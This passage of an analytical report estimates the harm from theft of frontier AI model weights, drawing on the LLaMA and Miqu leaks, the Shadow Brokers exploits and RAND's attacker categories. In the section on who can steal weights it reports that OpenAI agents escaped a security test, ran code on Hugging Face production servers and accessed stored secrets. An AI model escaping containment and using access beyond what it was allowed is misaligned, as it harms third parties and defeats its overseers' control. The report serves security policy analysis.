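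The leak gave developers around the world full access to a model of roughly GPT quality for the first time, according to VentureBeat. About a week later, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that runs compressed versions of LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Ollama, the program running on the exposed servers that SentinelLABS counted, was later built on llama.cpp. LLaMA's history suggests that if a stolen model's weights became public, volunteers might soon write software to run it. This would be harder for a closed frontier model, because its developer would not have published the design and the code to run it, as Meta had for LLaMA.

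Some people expected a wave of crime. *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* quotes the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". In June the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the risk of spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and asked how Meta had assessed the danger before releasing the model (U.S. Senate, 2023). They considered Meta's vetting minimal (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). Six weeks after the letter, Meta published a better model, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

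The market studies from that period do not connect any major criminal service to the leaked LLaMA model. WormGPT went on sale in June 2023, three months after the leak, but ran on GPT-J, an older and weaker model. Lin and colleagues identified the models behind seven services, and none ran on the leaked model, probably because OpenAI's models were better and easy to jailbreak at the time.

This does not prove Ladish wrong. Personalised spam is the kind of harm investigators are least able to trace to a model, since an email does not show what wrote it. They also had little time to look, because Meta released Llama 2 four and a half months after the leak. From then on, misuse of LLaMA was hard to distinguish from misuse of a model that Meta had given away. The evidence against a large, sudden rise in serious crime is stronger, but few people who knew what LLaMA could do would have predicted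 one.

### Miqu, January 2024

In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and users soon suspected that it came from Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed this and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, VentureBeat reported. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 so that the company could start working quickly with a few customers. The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a developer recognise its own model.

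The Decoder reported that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, in most early tests by users. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 scored higher. Anyone who wanted to misuse Miqu could therefore have done nearly as much with Mixtral, which was free and legal to download. The leak probably caused little additional harm, so the lack of reported crimes is little evidence about whether a much stronger model would be dangerous.

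Mistral does not appear to have tried to get the files removed. In a report titled *Ethical issue(s)*, a Hugging Face user asked the site to take them down, arguing that leaving them up would set a dangerous precedent.

Miqu is more useful as evidence of how weights leak. Mistral had given copies to a few selected customers, and an employee of one of them leaked the weights, so no break-in was needed. A thief who sold weights to a few buyers would also risk a leak, and those buyers would probably be less trustworthy than Mistral's customers.

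### Breaches in 2025 and 2026

Only one publicly reported theft in these two years appears to have involved weights. It happened at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October 2026, the company discovered that criminals were using its internal credentials. Later that month, intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. Fireworks eventually said that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the incomplete models as unfinished weights.

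The criminals who breached Fireworks were probably not after model weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks linked the breaches to a wave of LLMjacking, the hijacking of access to language models, which had cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day, according to Google's investigators. Thieves can resell hijacked access immediately, but they need to find hardware before they can run stolen weights.

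The intruders then used a key that the coding company Cursor had given Fireworks to open a store of records from coding agents. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), they used passwords in those records to tamper with a Claude Code extension. No report describes anybody using the stolen models, but this is weak evidence about frontier weights, because an unfinished model belonging to a Fireworks customer was probably an adapted open-weight model, worth little more to a criminal than the original. The breach is better evidence that a developer who lets other companies host its weights depends on the security of those companies and their suppliers.

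Other recent cases involved code or access. In September 2026, someone offered Mistral's code for sale. Mistral denied a new breach. The code looked much like material from a leak in May, according to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026).

### The Shadow Brokers release, April 2017

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a large set of tools for breaking into Windows computers on 14 April 2017 (CISA, *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits*, 2017). The group had obtained the tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Fortune (2017) reports that many people believed the group was a front for the Russian government, and that security experts feared amateurs all over the world would use the tools to cause a "Microsoft apocalypse".

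The most important tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files and could spread between machines without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, a month before the leak, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft patches most NSA Windows exploits*. The same fix blocked three other tools. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) lists nine leaked tools that its updates had already dealt with and three more that worked only on products it no longer supported.

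It is not clear who told Microsoft about the flaws. The company usually credits whoever reports a flaw, but it credited nobody for these. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) points out that the NSA must have realised a release was possible, because the Shadow Brokers had listed their tools in January. The obvious guess is that the NSA warned Microsoft. Microsoft said only that it may leave out a name for several reasons, such as the finder asking not to be named.

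A month's head start with a working fix did not prevent the damage, because so many organisations had not installed it.

| Attack | Began | Days after the release | Who was behind it | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adylkuzz | Between 24 April and 2 May | 10 to 18 | Unidentified criminals | Hijacked computers that mined cryptocurrency, perhaps for tens of thousands of dollars a day |
| WannaCry | 12 May | 28 | North Korea, according to US prosecutors | Hundreds of thousands of infected computers in more than 150 countries |
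| NotPetya | 27 June | 74 | Russian military intelligence, according to US prosecutors | Up to $10 billion |

Criminals were the first to use the leaked tools. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* describes a program that used two of them to put mining software on other people's computers. It had been running since 2 May at the latest, and nobody noticed until researchers were investigating WannaCry, according to Xconomy's *Proofpoint Uncovers Second Cyberattack That Uses Stolen NSA Tools*. Cisco Talos soon found two more malicious programs, Uiwix and EternalRocks, that used the same tools. Trend Micro's *Malware Using Exploits from Shadow Brokers Leak Reportedly in the Wild* reports that the developer of a ransomware program called AES-NI also claimed to be using EternalBlue, though criminals have reasons to exaggerate.

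WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself using EternalBlue, badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes WannaCry to a group working for the North Korean government. The same group had already stolen $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, so it did not need the leak to commit serious crimes.

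But the leak made WannaCry far worse. The group had released earlier versions without EternalBlue, and Symantec found that they had reached only a handful of organisations. With the leaked exploit added, much the same ransomware from the same attackers spread around the world in a day. This suggests that the leak of a strong tool can matter even to a capable state group. There is rarely such a clear before-and-after comparison for an AI model.

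It is harder to tell how much the leak contributed to NotPetya's damage. NotPetya destroyed data at companies and hospitals around the world, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) describes nearly $1 billion in losses at just three victims. One of them, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its most important computer systems for about a week. CyberScoop reports an estimate of up to $10 billion in losses worldwide. NotPetya used EternalBlue, but it also spread with passwords it stole from infected machines, so it could reach computers that had the fix. And if the Shadow Brokers were a Russian front, Russian military intelligence may have had the exploit before it was published, in which case the leak might account for little of the damage.

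The experts who gave warnings in April 2017 were right that the tools would cause havoc, but they were mostly wrong about who would cause it. Amateurs and ordinary criminals did use them, though the worst attacks came from governments. (The American charges are accusations, not convictions.)

### Why the exploits did more damage than the models

EternalBlue was a finished exploit. Someone who downloaded it could attack any of the millions of Windows computers that lacked the fix. LLaMA and Miqu could produce text, including phishing emails, but they could not break into a computer by themselves and were too weak to write an exploit like EternalBlue.

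A stolen frontier model would fall somewhere between the earlier leaks of model weights and hacking tools. Whoever had it would still need hardware, a harness and time to produce working exploits, as Epoch AI did when it had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox. But an exploit is a small file, and people who could never run the model can use one it has written. The most dangerous result of a theft might therefore be a handful of exploits that one competent group produces and then sells or loses control of, even if few people ever run the weights.

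Stolen models and stolen hacking tools also lose their value differently. Microsoft's fix made EternalBlue useless against every computer that installed it, but no fix can do that to a stolen model, because attackers can use it to find another flaw when developers repair the first. A stolen model loses its advantage when free models catch up or when defenders have repaired most of the flaws it can find. WannaCry succeeded 59 days after Microsoft released the fix, which suggests that defenders are slow to make repairs.

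### Public leaks and private possession

LLaMA, Miqu and the Shadow Brokers' tools all became public, so everyone knew they had leaked. Microsoft responded to the Shadow Brokers' release the same day. If a thief kept stolen weights private, there would be no public release to alert anyone.

Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye, a hacking group widely linked to China, had been using versions of some of the NSA's tools since March 2016, more than a year before the leak. Buckeye attacked a limited number of organisations in Asia and Europe, apparently to spy on them, and the public did not learn of this for three years. Once anyone could download the tools, attacks using them caused disruption worldwide.

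AI companies have also kept breaches secret. In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how its technology worked, though apparently no weights or training data. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, and the New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024).

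The people who got into Mythos in April 2026 were another small group with something almost nobody else had. Fortune reported that they found the model on the day Anthropic announced it, partly by using a contractor's access and partly by guessing its location from information that had leaked elsewhere. They used it regularly for about two weeks before Bloomberg revealed their access, but reportedly not for cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes that claim to a person familiar with the matter, who also provided screenshots and a demonstration. If it's true, they were probably curious rather than criminal. People who break into a laboratory to steal its weights would be much less likely to leave them unused.

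Selling stolen weights falls between keeping them and publishing them. A seller has to advertise, which can warn defenders, as the Shadow Brokers' sale list in January 2017 may have done. The group tried for months to sell its files but found few buyers, and eventually gave them away. Buyers of a stolen model could also copy and resell it, so it might not stay exclusive for long.

The harm from a theft depends on how many groups hold the weights, how long they can use them before defenders adapt, and how much damage each group does per month. Suppose a public leak gives 200 groups three useful months, while a private sale gives four groups 18 months because nobody knows about it. The leak allows 600 group-months of use and the sale 72, so each private holder would have to do more than eight times as much damage per month for the sale to cause equal harm. These numbers are invented, but attackers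 can differ that much. WannaCry's makers did far more than eight times the damage of the Adylkuzz miners. A government that wanted to spy rather than destroy might do little visible damage for years, as Buckeye did.

Even a public leak would help defenders less than a deliberate open release. Hospitals and software companies can lawfully use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in their own systems, but unlike criminals, many would hesitate to run a stolen model.

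## Whether the evidence carries over to stolen frontier weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a thief has to get past a developer's security, and a stolen model has an advantage only until something equally good is free. To see how much these differences matter, it helps to write marginal harm as a product. For one group of possible attackers it is roughly

$$\text{marginal harm} = N \times p \times q \times h \times W$$

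- *N* is the number of actors in the group who want to do harm. Forum posts, extremist chat rooms and the trade in uncensored chatbots are evidence about *N*, which should be much the same for a stolen model as for a free one.
- *p* is the chance that one of these actors obtains the weights. For an open-weight model it is practically 1, so the record of free models can't help anyone estimate it for a stolen one. The relevant evidence comes from studies of security at AI companies.
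- *q* is the chance that an actor who has the weights can run them well, which takes hardware, skill and a harness. The failures of beginners on forums and in attackers' own chat logs are evidence about *q*.
- *h* is the harm that such an actor does each month beyond what they would have done with the best alternative. Capability tests give some idea of it. Forensic reports rarely do, because they have no comparison group.
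- *W* is the exclusive window, the number of months for which the stolen weights are stronger than anything free to download. Release dates and test scores are evidence about *W*.

The comparison with an alternative in *h* comes from the debate about open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging such models by the risk they add to existing technology. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) lists the six steps of their method: identify the threat, estimate the risk without open models, consider the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily people could defend against it, and state the uncertainties. In early 2024, before any model could write exploits like those of Mythos Preview, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for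 finding software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

As free and jailbroken models improve, stealing a frontier model adds less harm, even if total harm is growing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases in risk, each judged only against the last, add up to a level nobody would have accepted at the start. Low marginal harm is a reason to worry less about one theft, but not about AI misuse in general.

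Each group of attackers needs its own estimate, because the people best able to steal weights are also the best able to use them. Suppose 990 small groups have no chance of obtaining the weights and ten strong groups have a 20% chance each. With the weights, a small group would have a 10% chance of running the model well and adding $10,000 of harm a month, while a strong group would have a 90% chance of running it well and adding $5 million. The expected harm is then 10 × 0.2 × 0.9 × $5 million, or $9 million a month. Multiplying the number of groups by the average chance of obtaining the weights, the average chance of running the model well and the average harm would give only about $13,000. These numbers are invented, but the recorded misuse of free models comes mainly from small and careless actors, and treating them as typical of all attackers leads to the same kind of error.

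### Who can steal weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024, sorts attacks into five categories by the effort behind them.

| Category | Comparable effort | Budget | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skill, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
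| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, insiders |
| 4 | 100 specialists with state support, for a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

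Insiders are in the third category despite having little money, because they already have access and because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and scored 38 methods of attack for each category of attacker. Amateurs have at most a 20% chance of succeeding through bribery, while the most capable actors in the third category have a 60% to 80% chance. The chance of finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw is also at most 20% for amateurs and 60% to 80% for the third category, and it exceeds 80% for states. Eight of the methods are probably beyond anyone below the fourth category. The estimates are for attacks on an average technology company with basic security, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so these are not the odds of stealing Claude or GPT.

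RAND also defines five security levels, each of which should stop the matching category of attacker. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier AI companies at about level 3. Lisa Thiergart estimated in a talk titled *Security* that most were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. Both estimates are roughly consistent with the assessments the Financial Times reported, though outsiders can't check any of them. If they are right, a leading intelligence agency could probably steal frontier weights, a major criminal group might manage it, and the people who buy WormGPT could not.

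The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also estimates that the leading states can carry out more than 100 category 4 operations a year, so they could make many attempts to steal weights.

The categories may be going out of date, because they measure an attacker mostly by people and money, and AI agents can now do some of the specialists' work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and accessed hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). These agents had a frontier laboratory's models and computing power, which an amateur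 doesn't have. Still, a small group with a model like GLM-5.3 may now be able to do what RAND expected only of a larger group, so *p* could be rising for the third category and perhaps the second.

### How small actors could get a stolen model

Most of the fraudsters, forum members and extremists who use free models could not steal frontier weights themselves. They would need someone else to sell or leak the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that whoever obtains the weights could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale.

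Whether a thief would spread stolen weights depends on the motive. Governments may be the most able to steal them, but a government that steals a model for espionage has good reasons to keep it secret, since sharing it would alert the developer and help the government's rivals. A criminal group is more likely to sell copies, and an angry or idealistic employee might post the files for everyone.

Suppose that governments have a 20% chance of stealing a given company's weights in a year and, if they do, a 5% chance of letting them spread. Suppose that for criminals and insiders the chances are 3% and 50%. Small actors would then have about a 1% chance a year of getting the weights through a government and a 1.5% chance of getting them through criminals or insiders. With these made-up figures, governments are nearly seven times as likely to steal the weights, but criminals and insiders add more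 to the risk from small actors.

North Korea doesn't fit this division because it has a state's hacking ability and steals money as criminals do. It could steal a model and use it for large thefts, without needing anyone to sell or leak it. Evidence from small criminals' use of free models has almost no bearing on that case.

A thief might take a developer's methods instead of its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied RAND's approach to these methods and pointed out that some could leak through a few lines of code or a short conversation. Such a leak would help an organisation that can train its own models, but a fraudster could not use it.

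### What it costs to run the weights

The memory a model needs is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up. Sources give slightly different sizes for GLM-5.3, but Z.ai's model page has the exact figures. The model has 753.3 billion weights, of which 751.2 billion take up one byte each and nearly all the rest two:

$$751.2 \times 1 + 2.1 \times 2 \approx 755 \text{ gigabytes}$$

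Another version stores each weight in two bytes and is twice as large. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and long agent sessions need the most.

Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them have 1,128 gigabytes, more than enough for the one-byte version. The technical site ApX calculates that the two-byte version needs 16. The table assumes a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, which is a guess. The size of the stolen model is also a guess, because developers of closed models keep their models' sizes secret.

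| Model | Memory for the weights | Chips | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, one byte per weight | 755 GB | 8 | $17,280 |
| GLM-5.3, two bytes per weight | 1,507 GB | 16 | $34,560 |
| Stolen model with 3 trillion weights, one byte each | 3,000 GB | 32 | $69,120 |

On these assumptions, an amateur with RAND's $1,000 budget could run the stolen model for about ten hours. A professional working alone with $10,000 could run it for just over four days, and a criminal syndicate with $1 million could run it for more than 14 months. Compression could reduce the cost by half or more, probably with some loss of quality. Several groups could also share one set of machines.

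Someone who attacks only occasionally would pay less for a hosted model than for rented hardware. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2, which is the same size as GLM-5.3, would cost $46 at the developer's prices. Eight rented chips cost $576 a day, so renting would become cheaper only at 13 or more such attacks a day, if the chips could handle that many. The holder of a stolen model has no cheap hosted service to use instead, unless another criminal offers one.

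RAND and Tse and colleagues seem to disagree about how hard it is to misuse stolen weights. RAND considers unrestricted misuse "eminently feasible" for anyone who has the weights, because it requires only computing power and the model's architecture, which a thief might be able to work out from the weights. Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced actors to manage it with the largest models. Both can be right, because anyone capable of stealing frontier weights can probably also afford to run them. Cost is a much bigger obstacle for people who get the weights second-hand.

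High running costs can also help a well-funded attacker. Withers (2025) argues in *Tipping the Scales* that defenders may not be able to afford the best AI for every system they protect, while an attacker can spend heavily on a few valuable targets. A thief with only 32 chips could still do serious damage by choosing those targets well.

### How long a stolen model would stay ahead

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which matched it at writing exploits, on 25 August, according to noze. Z.ai's model page also dates from that day, though KIberblick gives 28 August, which would make the leads below up to three days longer. A thief who took Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement would have had a lead in this skill for 140 days, or just under five months. Part of that time would have gone on finding hardware and getting the model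 to work. If the theft happens on day *T*, the set-up takes *s* days, and an equally good free model comes out on day *F*, the useful window is

$$W = \max(0,\; F - T - s)$$

The table assumes a set-up of 30 days.

| Date of theft | Days until GLM-5.3's release | Days of useful lead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February, two months before the announcement | 199 | 169 |
| 7 April, the day of the announcement | 140 | 110 |
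| 7 June | 79 | 49 |
| 7 August | 18 | 0 |

The February date assumes that Anthropic had finished the weights by then. A theft in August would have been nearly pointless for writing exploits, because an equally good model became free before the thief could have got the stolen one working. A buyer would have had even less time. If a thief stole the weights in April and took two months to find a buyer, who also needed 30 days to set up, the buyer would have had 49 days left.

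*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that stealing an unannounced model is probably no easier than stealing one already on sale, and possibly harder. But an early theft gives the thief extra time with the model, when its targets may be less protected. In February, Anthropic's partners had not yet started repairing the flaws that Mythos Preview could find, so a thief could have done more harm with it in a month then than in a month in the summer. An insider would also be well placed to steal early, since employees know about a model before anybody else does.

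The 140 days apply only to writing exploits. GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview at long, multi-stage attacks, so a stolen copy of Mythos Preview would have kept its lead in those beyond August. A stronger stolen model would also have kept its lead in writing exploits for longer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a score of 78.0% for Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's own test, so a thief who took Mythos 5 in June would still have had the better exploit writer when GLM-5.3 came out.

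A thief who stays inside a company's network could also take each new model as it appears. The thief's lead over free models would then last as long as the thief remained undetected and the company stayed ahead. Some of the harm would outlast that lead, because exploits written by a stolen model could still work months later, and hackers who had used them to enter a network could remain there long after free models caught up.

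### How the record could mislead

The record of criminal use of free models probably understates the danger from a thief who is already skilled. Such a thief would have a stronger model than any in that record, and could also choose which version to steal. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that AI companies keep internal versions of their models without safeguards, and others that they have trained to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks, in order to test them. Someone who stole one of these would not need to remove any refusals.

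If a model were stolen in secret, defenders would also have less warning than they had of GLM-5.3. They might already be fixing flaws, though, if the developer had warned them about its own model, as Anthropic did in April.

The record more likely overstates the danger from ordinary criminals. Far fewer people would have a stolen model than have GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. They would also lack the help that users of popular free models get. Within days of GLM-5.3's release, its documentation listed seven ways to run it and volunteers had published compressed copies in several formats, according to noze. Z.ai's model page later listed 37 compressed versions. Holders of a secret copy would have to do all this work themselves and would get no updates from the developer. If the weights leaked publicly, volunteers might do some of the work, as they did for LLaMA.

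Ordinary criminals can also get much of what a stolen model would offer by other means. Many attackers already use closed models such as Claude by disguising their requests or using stolen accounts. If their requests nearly always get through, a private copy of the same model would mainly offer secrecy. A stolen copy would add much more if the developer had never released the model or had restricted it to a few vetted customers, as happened with Mythos Preview. The availability of jailbroken models is therefore less reassuring about the theft of the models most worth stealing.

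A thief who wants to keep the theft secret also has to limit how they use the model. Running it on rented machines exposes the files to another company, and a sudden series of sophisticated attacks might lead investigators to suspect a theft. These risks would restrain a spy more than a gang that expects to lose its advantage within a few months anyway.

### Fraud

Evidence from free models carries over best to fraud. There are many fraudsters, and they have been able to use cheap models for years. Writing a convincing scam message doesn't take a frontier model. A fraudster who can use a small model on a home computer has little reason to pay tens of thousands of dollars a month to run a stolen one. In the formula, *N* is large but *h* is close to zero.

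Stolen weights would not give fraudsters much more anonymity either. Tse and colleagues explain that providers of closed models can mark AI-generated text and images so that others can recognise them, whereas people who run their own copy of a model can leave the marks out. Fraudsters can already do that with a free open-weight model.

For most fraud, the theft of a frontier model would probably matter less than the release of the next good small open-weight model. This could change if the frontier model were much better at long, personal deceptions, such as managing hundreds of false romances at once without a person checking the messages. But a fraudster would still need bank accounts to receive the money and a way to launder it.

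### Intrusion

Whether the evidence on break-ins carries over depends on the target. The groups that CrowdStrike studied were able to break into hospitals and government sites with older models because those targets had ordinary security problems. A stolen frontier model would let such groups attack more targets, but a free model would let them do much the same, and money would limit them either way. The existing record is therefore a reasonable guide to what they would do with a stolen model.

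Evidence from open-weight models is a poor guide to attacks on well-protected targets. GLM-5.3 made no progress against Chrome in Epoch AI's experiment, while researchers at XBOW broke into Chrome with a closed OpenAI model. If only a stolen model can break into such targets, *h* could be very large, and so could the total harm, even with only one or two thieves.

The exclusive window also matters more for intrusion than for fraud. Five months would be enough for a capable group to find flaws in widely used software, enter many networks and hide there. A large criminal group would probably turn that access into money quickly, through ransomware or theft, while a government might keep it for years. In the short term, a stolen model would probably add most to intrusion by these few strong actors, and the record of free models is least informative about them.

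### Mass-casualty attacks

For mass-casualty attacks, the formula is useful mainly for showing how little anyone knows. Suppose that five groups want to carry out a biological attack that would kill 10,000 people. Each has a 1% chance of obtaining a stolen model in a given year and a 5% chance of using it well. The model then adds one percentage point to the group's chance of success. The expected number of additional deaths from that year's thefts is

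$$5 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 0.25$$

If each of the three probabilities were ten times higher, the result would be 250. Nothing in the record of free models rules out either set of figures. (The last two factors here cover the whole attempt, so there is no separate monthly rate or window.)

A hacker can use a new exploit the same day, but someone preparing a biological weapon might need months or years to obtain materials and learn the practical work. A free model as good as the stolen one could appear before they finished, and the theft would then only have given them an earlier start. But nobody has measured how far free models trail closed ones in biology as carefully as AISI has in hacking, so the lag could be much longer than five months. *Closing the AI Security Gap* considers a jump in biological capability like Mythos Preview's jump in hacking plausible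 within six to twelve months, and expects defences to take longer to develop than those against hacking.

The people most likely to want to cause an epidemic are rarely able to steal a model. RAND puts even well-resourced terrorist organisations no higher than the third of its five categories of attacker capability. Most states that could steal the weights have little reason to cause an epidemic that might reach their own people. So the danger comes mostly from theft by criminals or insiders, or from a government that loses control of its copy.

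### What security against weaker attackers achieves

Level 3 security is useful even if the best state hackers can still get in, because it should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, who are the thieves most likely to sell or publish what they take.

In the earlier example, perfect security against criminals and insiders would reduce the chance of a theft only slightly, from about 22% to 20% a year. The chance that small actors get the weights would fall from about 2.5% to 1%. That reduction would be worthwhile for preventing terrorism and ordinary crime, but it would do almost nothing to prevent espionage or large thefts by a state such as North Korea.

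Level 3 security can still fail, and RAND points out that the chance of at least one successful attack grows with the number of attempts. If a company stops 95% of serious criminal attempts and faces 20 in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). The company would also have to keep improving its defences as AI makes small groups more capable, or its security would in practice fall from level 3 to level 2.

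Stopping the strongest states from stealing weights is much harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for level 5, is meant to defend against operations by institutions whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect know-how and found that comparable protection could require isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, and limits on remote work and travel. Some of these measures might need government help and years of preparation.

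A company that can't protect everything this well could start with its newest and most dangerous models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends stronger protection for internal models that are riskier than anything the company has released. The formula supports this, since those models have the longest window and probably add the most harm per month. RAND notes that once weights are public, guarding particular copies no longer has any value. Much the same applies to a closed model once a free one equals it in every dangerous skill. GLM-5.3 has equalled Mythos Preview only in writing exploits, so Anthropic still has good reason to guard Mythos Preview.
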